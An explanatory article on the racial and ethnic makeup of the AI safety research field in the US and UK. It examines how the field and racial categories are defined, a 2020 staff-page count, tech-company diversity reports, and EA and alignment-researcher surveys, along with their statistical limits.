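# Racial and ethnic composition of the AI safety field

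## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and how race is recorded

AI safety research is technical and policy research that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Technical researchers work on the systems themselves. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, while others look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check, or try to break a model's safeguards before others do. Policy research, usually called AI governance, covers laws, standards and institutions.

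Critics have said for some years that the AI safety field is too white, but nobody has a full count of its members in the United States or the United Kingdom to test this claim. The evidence consists of staff pages, surveys, application records and official statistics on related occupations. The people who compiled them defined the field and classified people by race in different ways, so their percentages mean little unless the reader knows which definitions they used.

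### The field and its size

Safety researchers work for four main kinds of employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams alongside their product teams. Other researchers work at independent non-profits, many of them small, or at university centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Governments also employ safety researchers, notably at the UK's AI Security Institute.

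*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed recent estimate: about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Several part-time posts can add up to one full-time equivalent, so the number of people is somewhat higher. The post's author listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made "an intuitive guess". The same author's figure for 2022 was 400. The post gives growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others. If those rates held for another year, the total in late 2026 would be near 1,400.

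Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted. At companies, the author counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which excludes an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. The dataset listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter put its safety team above 40. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure, or 900 to 1,200 instead of 600. The author attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a changed method of projecting backwards. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page from the EA Crux Project, attributes a much broader estimate to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: "several thousand people" working on major AI risks when researchers at large labs and in academia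 are included.

The same problem arises within a single institute. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 predecessor of the LessWrong count, the author found 21 senior and junior research fellows at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Many of them also worked elsewhere, and the author chose five as a conservative count. A reader objected that one of the five was already listed under another Cambridge centre and that a second did not seem to work on safety, which would leave three.

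The choice of boundary can change the field's measured racial composition, because the people just outside it may differ from those inside. Suppose that 1,100 people in a narrow count are 70% white, and a wider count adds another 1,100, mostly at companies and universities, who are 50% white. (Both percentages are invented.) The field is then 70% white by the narrow count and 60% by the wide one. A few hires can also affect the percentages, since eleven people are one percentage point in a field of 1,100.

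No census of the field exists, because AI safety has no professional body or licence and its employers run no common survey. Doctors in the UK, by contrast, must register with the General Medical Council, which can ask all of them about ethnicity. Government statistics can't fill the gap, because neither country's official list of occupations has an entry for the work, and a general survey that reached one worker in a hundred would find only about eleven of the field's 1,100. In the UK, ethnicity is also "special category" data under privacy law. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Standards for ethnicity data* (2023) say that anyone who collects it needs a lawful basis and a further legal condition, and must protect people's identities when publishing it. A charity with ten staff can hardly publish a breakdown without identifying individuals.

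### The American categories

In the US, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, decides which racial categories federal agencies use, through Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) gives its history. The first version, from 1977, had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and, separately, two ethnic categories (Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin). A person of mixed descent went into whichever category best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 version split Pacific Islanders from Asians and made self-identification the preferred method, and from 2000 Americans could tick more than one race on the census.

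The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) merged the race and Hispanic questions into one. Respondents may choose one or more of seven categories. Five were already race categories in the 1997 version: White, Black, Asian, Pacific Islander (which includes Native Hawaiians) and American Indian (which includes Alaska Natives and the indigenous peoples of Central and South America). The other two are Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African.

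One reason for the merger was that the two separate questions no longer suited many Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. The Middle Eastern category is new. The Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* explains that the 1997 rules generally count Middle Eastern respondents as white, including many who do not think of themselves that way. The Office of Management and Budget describes all seven categories as sociopolitical constructs, not an attempt to define race biologically.

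The 2024 standard is formally in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it and some have reverted to the old categories. Agencies originally had until September 2025 to submit plans for the change. That deadline was extended to March 2026, and then to March 2027 by a notice from the Office of Management and Budget (2026), which kept the final compliance date of March 2029. In May 2026 the Census Bureau reverted to the 1997 categories for the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026). At the end of 2026, it is therefore safest to assume that an American figure uses the older categories unless its table has a Middle Eastern line.

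The next census may not ask about race. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed new limits on demographic questions, arguing that "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort the count (*Decennial Census of the Population of Americans*, 2026). Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) reported that race questions on the American Community Survey could stay, but statisticians use the ten-yearly census as the benchmark for such surveys. The proposal would also leave out people without lawful permanent status. A draft excluded holders of the H-1B visa for skilled workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). American technology employers rely heavily on that visa. The proposal is not yet settled. The campaign group Hands Off Our Census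 (2026) counted 149,928 public comments when the consultation closed on 2 November, and the Bureau must tell Congress by April 2027 which topics the census will cover.

### The British categories

The census of England and Wales has asked about ethnic group since 1991. In the 2021 version, people first choose one of five broad groups (Asian, Black, Mixed or Multiple, White, Other) and then one of 19 narrower options, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Ethnic group, England and Wales* (2022). Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. The Northern Irish form has a box for Filipino but not for Pakistani, and the Scottish form has one for Polish. The categories also change over time. Chinese people were in the "Other" group in 2001 and under "Asian" from 2011, according to the UK government's *Ethnic groups*, so an older British figure for "Asian" staff may leave them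 out.

British and American tables both have lines for Asian, Black and White, but their other categories differ. This table shows the answer that people of various backgrounds would most likely choose on each form, though they are free to choose another.

| Background | US, 1997 rules | US, 2024 rules | England and Wales, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Asian | Asian | Asian: Chinese |
| Mexican | Hispanic, plus a race on a second question | Hispanic or Latino | No box; a write-in answer |
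| Lebanese | White | Middle Eastern or North African | Other: Arab |
| Iranian | White | Middle Eastern or North African | No box; a write-in answer |
| Polish | White | White | White: any other White background |
| One white and one Asian parent | White and Asian | White and Asian | Mixed: White and Asian |

The US and British classifications differ most in how they treat Hispanic people. The US treats them as a main group. In England and Wales, 76,000 people, or 0.1% of the population, wrote in "Hispanic or Latin American" under the "Other" heading, but that number excludes any who chose another heading. The two systems also record mixed descent differently. The British form has a separate group for it, whereas American respondents tick several boxes and statisticians decide how to count them. The Office of Management and Budget permits three methods: counting each person once under every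 group they ticked, so that the percentages add up to more than 100; listing each combination separately; or putting everyone with more than one answer into a single multiracial group.

The phrase "ethnic minority" can mislead American readers because it can include white people. In one chart, the Office for National Statistics uses it for all 18 groups other than "English, Welsh, Scottish, Northern Irish or British", including white Irish, Polish and German residents. By that definition, minorities made up 25.6% of the population of England and Wales in 2021. People outside the broad White group made up 18.3%.

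### Race, nationality and country of birth

Birthplace, nationality and race or ethnicity are separate facts about a researcher. Someone who was born in Mumbai to Indian parents and later became a British citizen would most likely still tick "Indian" under "Asian". A white South African and a Black South African share a nationality but differ in race. The concepts overlap, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity lists birthplace and nationality, along with language, skin colour and religion, among the things people base their sense of ethnicity on. But the UK census asks about national identity separately, and the Office of Management and Budget treats nationality as only one component of racial identity.

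The distinction between nationality and race matters in a field that recruits across borders. An office with staff from twelve European countries may be entirely white. US degree statistics add a complication because they count students on temporary visas in a separate category and don't report their race.

### Self-reported and perceived race

Race can be self-reported, meaning a person chooses it on a form, or perceived, meaning an observer assigns it, usually from a photograph or a name. American census-takers once recorded perceived race on doorsteps, until the Census Bureau moved to forms that people mostly filled in themselves, according to *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025) from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association. Official guidance in both countries now favors self-report, with other methods as a fallback.

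Self-report has its own faults. Some people skip the question, and they may differ from those who answer. The Office for Equality and Opportunity warns that others give the answer they think the questioner will accept. A person's answer can change over the years. Wording also affects answers. When American officials tested a note telling respondents that they could report more than one group, noticeably fewer people reported more than one, and the Office of Management and Budget dropped the note. In interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants who had ticked both Black and Hispanic at recruitment ticked only Hispanic when they saw the combined question. British guidance calls for a "prefer not to say" box, but American agencies are not allowed to offer one, although answering is nearly always voluntary. Readers may want to check whether the people who declined are still in the denominator,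 because this changes each group's percentage.

An observer who records race from a staff page can assign everyone a category, without anyone refusing to answer. But the observer will make mistakes, mostly about people of mixed descent, light-skinned Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, and anyone whose surname came by marriage or adoption. A 2020 count of staff at longtermist organisations, which choose their work mainly for its effect on the long-run future, used this method. Some commenters on the American revision pointed out that discrimination depends on how others see a person, so an observer's guess may be the better measure for studying discrimination.

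### One team, several percentages

A hypothetical team of ten works at a non-profit in Berkeley. Four are white Americans and one is a white German. One is an American whose parents came from India, one is a Chinese citizen, and one is an Indian citizen. The other two are a Black American and an American with one white and one Asian parent. The German, Chinese and Indian citizens are on temporary visas.

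| Question | Who counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many are non-white? | Everyone not solely white | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| How many belong to an underrepresented minority? | Black, Hispanic and Native American people | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| How many are non-white, if nonresidents have no recorded race? | The same as in the first row, less the three on visas | 3 of 7, or 43% |

"Underrepresented minority" is a term from American science statistics that usually excludes Asian people, which is why the second figure is so much lower than the first. The third figure comes from applying to staff the rule used for students in degree statistics. This rule changes the Asian share most. Three of the ten staff are solely Asian, but only one of the seven whose race remains on record is, so the share falls from 30% to 14%.

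How race is recorded can change the figures again. If an observer records the colleague with one Asian parent as white, the team's non-white share drops from 50% to 40%. If the team fills in a survey instead and the Black member skips the race question, the share for underrepresented minorities drops from 10% to zero. If the team moved to London and filled in a British census form, the German and the four white Americans would most likely tick "any other White background", which would make everyone on the team an ethnic minority in the broadest official sense.

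## What staff pages and company reports show

There seems to be only one published count by race of people at organisations close to AI safety, and it is almost seven years old. In early 2020 an anonymous author went through the team pages of 21 organisations and posted the results on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA supplied much of the safety field's early staff and money. The pages listed 459 people, and the author judged 65 of them (14%) to be people of colour, meaning anyone who did not appear to be solely white.

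By contrast, more than half of US employees at Google and Microsoft were people of colour in 2024, when the companies last published figures. But almost none of them work on AI safety, and many of the people in the 2020 count did not either.

### The 2020 count

The author looked at longtermist organisations and programmes, all in the US or the UK. The author started with prominent groups, added recipients of Long-Term Future Fund grants, and made changes after hearing from people who worked in the area. The list ranged from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which does technical research, to 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

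The author classified each person as white or as a person of colour by looking at the photograph on the team page and sometimes searching the web for more. Anyone who looked multiracial counted as a person of colour. The author expected to have misclassified some people but thought few cases were ambiguous.

Some team pages listed only employees, while others included interns, volunteers and people who had left. A separate tally of "core staff" therefore left out board members, freelancers, interns and research affiliates. This made little difference to the total, with people of colour holding 13% of core staff positions. At 10 of the 21 organisations, the core staff was entirely white.

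The differences by seniority were larger. People of colour held 4% of leadership positions, which included chief executives and board members, 14% of professional positions, such as researcher and analyst, and 25% of support positions. Support positions included operations and administrative staff, interns, volunteers, freelancers and part-timers. Nearly 30% of past and current interns, volunteers, freelancers and contractors were people of colour, so the 25% partly reflects people in short-term or unpaid roles.

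Among former staff, 17% were people of colour. The author wondered whether people of colour were more likely than their white colleagues to leave. The figure is weak evidence for this because only some organisations list their former staff, and those organisations may have been more diverse than the rest.

Asian people were by far the largest group among the 65 people of colour. Only three people in the sample were Black (0.7%) and about five were Hispanic (1.1%). One of the three Black people was the actor Morgan Freeman, who sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

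People of colour made up 20% of core staff at the seven university-based groups and 3% at the other 14 organisations, which were mostly independent charities. Every university-based group had at least two people of colour on its core staff. Of the other 14 organisations, ten had none and four had one each.

The longtermist organisations had a smaller share of people of colour than any of the populations the author compared them with, though the author conceded that the right comparison was not obvious. People of colour made up 15% of academic staff at UK universities, 17% of members of the American Philosophical Association, 18% of Oxford undergraduates, 19.5% of the EA community and 40% of students at the most research-intensive American universities. They were often a majority in top American computer science programmes.

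### Nine fellows out of fifteen

One entry on the list was a fellowship rather than an employer. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, ran its AI Fellowship with improving diversity as an explicit goal. The author judged 9 of the 15 fellows (60%) to be people of colour, while no other organisation in the sample reached 30%. The fellows made up 6% of the core staff counted but 26% of the people of colour.

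One of the two people who ran the fellowship pointed out in the comments that it was a scholarship for PhD students and that the fellows were not employees or staff. The table shows the share of people of colour among core staff with and without the fellows. The author gave all the percentages except the 16%, which is calculated from the others.

| Core staff | With the fellows | Without the fellows |
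|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 13% | 10% |
| University-based, both countries | 20% | About 16% |
| University-based, US | 42% | 25% |
| University-based, UK | 15% | 15% |
| Other organisations, both countries | 3% | 3% |
| Other organisations, US | 5% | 5% |
| Other organisations, UK | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column, which leaves out the fellows, is better for questions about staff. For questions about researchers, it may be reasonable to include the fellows, since PhD students do research. The contrast between universities and other employers appears in both columns.

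The comparison between the two countries depends more on whether the fellows are counted. American organisations had a higher share of people of colour than British ones when the fellows were included, but a lower share when they were excluded. Even without the fellows, American groups had the higher share both inside and outside universities. The British share was higher overall because most British staff worked at universities, where people of colour were more common, while most of the remaining American staff worked elsewhere.

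These groups are also small. Without the fellows, the American university figure covers only CHAI, which, judging by the percentages, had about 16 core staff, four of them people of colour. The author compared CHAI's 25% with the 40% among students at research-intensive American universities, a shortfall of 38%, and the British groups' 15% with the 22% among students at leading UK universities, a shortfall of 31%. Hiring one more person of colour at CHAI would have reduced its shortfall by more than the difference between the two.

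### Objections to the method

The most serious objection in the comments was that photographs undercount people of mixed race. A commenter with access to the raw data from the EA movement's survey noted that about a third of its non-white respondents, or 6.4% of all respondents, were of mixed race.

If 6.4% of the 459 people were of mixed race, that would be about 29 people. The author recalled counting some people who might have been mixed as people of colour, perhaps five (1% of the sample). If the author recorded the other 24 as white, the true number of people of colour was about 89, or 19% of the sample, rather than 65. The gap between the longtermist organisations and the wider EA community would then disappear.

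The author accepted that the two might be close, but gave a reason to doubt that the error was so large. Most people of colour in both groups were Asian, so many of the mixed-race people probably had one Asian parent, and about half of those would have an Asian surname. The author remembered few people, if any, who had such a name and looked white. The objection also matters less for the other comparisons, since even 19% is less than half of the 40% at research-intensive American universities.

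A second weakness is that the 14% figure covers charities, funders and research groups around AI safety, including their administrators, rather than AI safety researchers specifically. Only about a quarter of the organisations had an explicit focus on AI and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The author included everyone at 80,000 Hours and at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community, because it was unclear which of them did longtermist work. The author also included the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. At Open Philanthropy, however, the author counted only the leadership and those whose job titles suggested full-time longtermist work, which left out some people of colour who did such work part-time.

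DeepMind and OpenAI were missing. DeepMind was on the original list but had no team page, and an adviser told the author that neither company counted as longtermist. A commenter at DeepMind wrote that everyone above them in the hierarchy was non-white. One reporting line can't represent a whole company, but both companies were large employers of safety researchers, and the racial makeup of their staff might have differed from that of the charities.

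Staff changes also quickly made the figures out of date. 80,000 Hours, whose core staff had looked entirely white in February, replied that it would soon have two people of colour among 13 core staff, or 15%. It had made both job offers before the count, but one person had only recently started and visas were still in progress. The share fell at the Long-Term Future Fund, which replaced the only person of colour on its management committee.

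Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The safety field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 by the LessWrong estimates, so most of today's researchers joined after the author looked at the pages. The 2020 figures are good evidence that longtermist charities were overwhelmingly white at that time and employed very few Black or Hispanic people, but they aren't evidence of whether this is still true.

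There also seems to be no study that infers ethnicity from the names of AI safety authors, as researchers have done in other fields. Software in such studies compares each name with population records and gives a probability for each group. This would be easy to do for published papers, and would include people at companies that have no staff pages. It would work fairly well for Chinese, Korean and Indian names, but poorly for Black Americans, who often share surnames with white Americans. It would also miss people who do safety work without publishing.

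### What the large companies last published

For about a decade, big technology companies published the racial make-up of their US workforces every year. Meta began in June 2014, about a month after Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Gazetteer SF. These figures come mainly from employees reporting their own race, whereas the 2020 author guessed from photographs.

Google's last report was its *2024 Diversity Annual Report* (2024), which covered 2023. Of its US employees, 45.7% were Asian, 45.3% white, 7.5% Latino, 5.7% Black and 0.9% Native American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google ends hiring targets tied to diversity* (2025). These shares add up to 105.1% because the "plus system" that Google (2019) described counts multiracial employees in every group they identify with. In its federal filings, Google put these employees under "Two or more races".

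The white figure of 45.3% therefore includes people who are only partly white, so the share who are solely white must be lower. If everyone gave an answer, people of colour were at least 54.7% of Google's US workforce.

Microsoft's *2024 Global Diversity & Inclusion Report* (2024) also put the white share of the US workforce at 45.3%, but it listed multiracial employees separately, at 2.9%, and kept people who declined to answer in the denominator. Asian employees made up 36.4%, Hispanic employees 8.0% and Black employees 6.6%. The figures are for June 2024 and exclude some subsidiaries. The white share was 50.2% in 2020.

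Meta published its last data, for 2023, in its *Data index* in September 2024. In 2022, 46.5% of its US employees were Asian, 6.7% Hispanic and 4.9% Black, according to GlobalData.

All three companies had proportionally fewer people of colour at the top. White people held 62.2% of executive posts at Microsoft in 2024, and 57.6% of leadership roles at Meta in June 2022, according to Statista's *Distribution of Meta Platforms employees in the United States*. At Google, the Black share of leadership rose from 2.6% in 2020 to 5.1% in the 2024 report, while the Hispanic share rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% (Fortune, 2025). The longtermist organisations of 2020 had a similar pattern, but at a much lower level.

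### Why the reports stopped

By November 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta had all stopped publishing workforce diversity data, according to UnHerd (2025). Political pressure had grown after Donald Trump returned to office in January and signed orders against diversity programmes in government and among federal contractors. Google, a federal contractor, dropped its diversity hiring targets in February, citing those orders and recent court decisions.

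The companies said little about whether they would publish the figures again. Microsoft told HR Brew (2025) that it was "not doing a traditional report this year" and had moved to stories, videos and other formats. A Meta spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that future disclosure depended on "the legal & policy landscape".

The official count behind many of these reports has now ended too. From 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had to file a form called the EEO-1 each year with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The form asked for the number of workers by sex and race in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). In July 2026, the commission proposed abolishing the form. It voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December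 (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

The commission's majority argued that the agency could enforce the law through its own investigations, and that the data might encourage employers to discriminate in order to correct statistical imbalances. The commission's only Democratic member, Kalpana Kotagal, replied in July that the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

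As You Sow, a shareholder group, also objected. Its statement, *Department of Labor Eliminates Reporting of Critical Workforce Composition Data* (2026), argued that voluntary reports can't replace a compulsory form because each company can choose its own categories, definitions and dates, or publish nothing. Google and Microsoft, for example, report the same white percentage but count multiracial people differently.

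The form could not have shown who works on AI safety, because one of its ten job categories, "professionals", grouped research scientists with software engineers, accountants and lawyers. But every sizeable AI company had to count its staff in the same way for the form, so any company that wanted to publish a comparable breakdown already had one.

### One team in a large workforce

Even a recent company-wide figure would be very weak evidence about a safety team's composition, because the team is such a small part of the company. Alphabet had 183,323 employees at the end of 2024. A team of 40, roughly the size that one LessWrong commenter gave for Google DeepMind's safety staff, is about one employee in 4,600. Google's published percentages would hardly change whether all 40 were white or none were.

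Racial composition also varies greatly between jobs in the same company. Microsoft's last report makes this clear, because it broke down the US workforce by role:

| Microsoft's US staff, June 2024 | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roles | 36.4% | 45.3% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Technical roles | 40.4% | 42.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Data centre roles | 7.0% | 61.3% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
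| Non-technical roles | 18.4% | 56.8% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Executives | 25.9% | 62.2% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The row for technical roles is an imperfect stand-in for technical safety researchers, because Microsoft's definition of "technical" also includes hardware engineers, programme managers and the data centre staff in the next row. Demographics can also differ considerably between employers doing similar work. At GitHub, a software company that Microsoft owns but reports on separately, 17.2% of US employees were Asian, less than half the share at Microsoft. At Meta, 55.8% of technical staff were Asian in June 2022.

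Google's racial percentages, which it no longer publishes, covered only employees in the US. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the figures left out much of one of the largest corporate safety teams.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much smaller than Google, and safety researchers make up a larger share of their staff, so their company-wide figures would be somewhat more informative. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes its own racial breakdown.

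Company safety teams recruit partly from the same computing graduates as the rest of the industry, and partly from the community that the 2020 author counted. If the teams resemble their companies, the field is a good deal less white than the old staff pages suggest, but if they resemble the charities, its composition may have changed little. Without a count of the teams themselves, the company reports can't show which they resemble more.

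## What surveys of researchers and the effective altruism community show

No published survey seems to report the race of AI safety researchers as a group. In the 2024 EA Survey, 75% of respondents were white, but most respondents don't work on AI. Another 2024 survey reached about 125 safety researchers, but its write-up doesn't mention race. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts of every kind in the US. Half of them were Asian and about a third were white.

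### The EA Survey

The EA Survey is an online questionnaire for people in the effective altruism community. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents, of whom 1,866 gave their race or ethnicity. White people made up 75.0%, Asian people 10.3%, and people with two or more identities 4.9%. All other groups, including Black and Hispanic people, made up the remaining 9.8%.

The white share was much higher in 2017:

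| Year | Answers on race | White | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 1,130 | 88.5% | 86.7–90.3% |
| 2018 | 2,614 | 83.4% | 81.9–84.8% |
| 2019 | 2,100 | 80.5% | 78.9–82.2% |
| 2020 | 1,569 | 81.5% | 79.6–83.4% |
| 2022 | 3,158 | 78.0% | 76.6–79.5% |
| 2024 | 1,866 | 75.0% | 73.0–77.0% |

The confidence intervals show how much each percentage could vary by chance if the respondents were a random sample of the community. The total fall of 13.5 points is much too large to be due to chance. The one-point rise between 2019 and 2020 could easily be chance, and the drop between 2022 and 2024 is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

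The respondents aren't a random sample, because people choose whether to take part, and far fewer did in 2024 than in 2022. The number of white respondents fell by 43%, from 2,464 to 1,399, and the number of other respondents fell by 33%, from 694 to 467. So the white share went down even though fewer people of colour answered.

About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents whom the organisers could track did not reappear in 2024. Some may have left the movement, while others may have skipped the survey or given a different email address. The trend could reflect a change in the movement, in who fills in the form, or in both. The organisers say that nobody knows the community's true make-up, and they suspect that less engaged people are less likely to respond.

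People who joined the movement recently were less likely to be white than people who joined early. (The organisers' sentence on this is garbled, but they compare the pattern to the one for gender, where recent joiners included fewer men.) This may mean that recruitment has become more diverse, or that people of colour leave sooner, so few remain from the early years. The survey rarely reaches people who have left, so its results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

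The 75% figure covers respondents worldwide. In 2024, 34.4% of respondents lived in the US, 13.5% in the UK and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Respondents in most of those other European countries were overwhelmingly white. Asian respondents were more common in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Among cities with many respondents, London, Seattle, Chicago, Toronto and New York tended to be the most diverse.

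The white share in the US and the UK is therefore probably below 75%. If 88% of respondents in the rest of Europe were white, which is only a guess, the share among all other respondents would be 69%. That figure is a rough guide to the US and the UK because it also covers the 20% of respondents who lived outside Europe and the US.

About 34% of respondents in Britain originally came from another country, compared with 12% in the US. The survey's standard answer options nevertheless follow American racial categories.

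### People who tick more than one box

In 2019, respondents could select more than one racial or ethnic identity. Of those who answered, 80.5% selected only white, 6.4% selected white and another identity, and 13.1% did not select white. The non-white share was therefore 13.1% if people who selected white and another identity are counted as white, and 19.5% if they are not. The table above does not count them as white.

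One of the survey's analysts noted that the 6.4% might identify as mixed race, as white or as people of colour. The most common combination was white and Hispanic, which someone from a white Argentine family could tick without thinking of themselves as mixed.

The published percentages are also easy to misread because respondents could give more than one answer, so the groups overlap and can't simply be added up. The organiser of a smaller 2019 survey on experiences of ethnic diversity in EA corrected a comparison with the EA Survey after the analyst explained this problem.

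The choice of definition also affects the comparison with the 2020 count of longtermist staff, because the 14% in that count is well below 19.5% but slightly above 13.1%.

The trend since 2019 doesn't depend on the definition. Even if everyone who reported two or more identities in 2024 was partly white, about 20% of respondents had no white identity, compared with 13.1% in 2019.

### Respondents who work on AI

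Most EA Survey respondents are not AI safety researchers. In 2024, only 28.7% said their main approach to doing good was working full-time on an important cause, which could be global poverty or animal welfare rather than AI. Another 26.5% mainly gave money. Research on any subject was the main career strategy of 18.5%. The survey also leaves out safety researchers who have no connection with EA.

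A racial breakdown of the respondents who work on AI, or who prioritise it over other causes, would be much more useful, but the published 2024 results on demographics and geography don't include one. The organisers could probably produce it, since they ask about both race and causes, and they invite requests for further analysis. One of their analysts mentioned in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that they had more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. Even if only 200 of these people worked on AI, the margin of error for their white share would be about six percentage points.

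The closest published result compares the career strategies of white respondents with those of everyone else. White respondents were slightly more likely to be "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income. The organisers found no other statistically significant difference, so white people and people of colour were about equally likely to pursue research. However, the survey could have missed small differences. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the white share of those pursuing research could have been between 71% and 79%.

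White respondents and respondents of colour differed more in how they currently try to do good. Among respondents of colour, 34.5% were mainly building skills to have an impact later, compared with 23.5% of white respondents. Giving was the focus for 29.5% of white respondents and 17.6% of respondents of colour. The people now preparing for jobs in EA's cause areas may therefore be less white than those who already have such jobs, though it is unclear how many are preparing for AI safety.

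Geographic differences are weak evidence in the other direction. Respondents in the UK and the rest of Europe gave AI risk a higher priority than those in the US and the rest of the world did. Respondents in continental Europe were mostly white, so people who prioritize AI may be somewhat whiter than the community as a whole. But a country's average doesn't show which of its residents prioritize AI most.

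### The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

Alignment research is the part of technical safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In early 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong. Its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, linked to an anonymous online form and promised a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who completed it.

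*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents. That is about a fifth of the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 LessWrong estimate, although some respondents may not belong in that total. Most were under 30. Roughly 40% had been involved in the area for at least two years, and 18% led or helped lead an organisation.

The respondents who named their organisations listed about two dozen. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the non-profits Redwood Research, METR and FAR AI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MATS, a large research fellowship. An organisation needed only one respondent to appear, so the list is little guide to how many people came from each. Google DeepMind and the British government's safety institute are not on the list, but their staff may have taken part without naming an employer.

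Some readers doubted that the sample represented established researchers. One commenter, who had started the survey and given up, expected it to attract junior people who were less involved in the field and valued their time less. Another had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research training programme whose funding was then in doubt. This commenter filled in the survey largely for the donation and wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 in donations, more than any other organisation.

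AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This is good evidence that most of them did alignment research, but the sample could still be junior, since someone with a grant and a year's experience can be near the start of a career. Seniority also mattered for at least one result. The second commenter found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

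Racial composition could also differ between junior and senior researchers, but Berg and colleagues don't report it. Their write-up covers gender, age, politics, personality and moral values, but they don't mention whether the form asked about race. AE Studio put the anonymised answers in a public code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, where readers can check for a race column.

Comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* suggest that the survey did not ask about race. A reader asked whether the company had missed any important kinds of diversity, such as geographic or cultural diversity. In reply, the company mentioned only a question about geography, with a comparison of researchers in urban areas and elsewhere, and agreed that the survey had not looked at other sources of diversity.

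The survey gives a reason not to treat the EA community as a proxy for safety researchers. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. Men outnumbered women by about two to one in the EA group and about nine to one among the alignment researchers. The two groups might also differ by race, but the difference in gender ratios doesn't indicate in which direction.

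### What 125 answers could show

Even if the survey had asked about race, a sample of this size could have measured only the largest groups well. If 75% of a random sample of 125 people were white, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points either way. That would be enough to show that most researchers are white, but not whether the share was 70% or 80%.

The results for small groups would be much less informative. Even if none of the 125 respondents were Black, that would not show that there were almost no Black researchers, because a random sample can easily miss a small group. If a share *p* of the population is Black, each randomly chosen person has a probability of 1 − *p* of not being Black, so the probability that a sample of 125 includes no Black people is (1 − *p*)^125.

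If 2% of researchers were Black, a survey of 125 people would have about an 8% chance (0.98^125) of including no Black researchers. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the true share of Black researchers at the value that would make this chance 5%, which is about 2.4% for a survey of 125 people.

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives the same answer. When a random sample of *n* people contains nobody from a group, the upper limit for the group's share, *p*, is about 3/*n*. This limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* ≈ 3. Among 600 technical researchers, 2.4% would be about 14 people.

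Finding a few people from the group would still leave its share uncertain. If three of the 125 respondents were Black, the observed share would be 2.4%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%, or 3 to 42 people in a field of 600. If a survey found nobody from the group, it would need about 300 respondents to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

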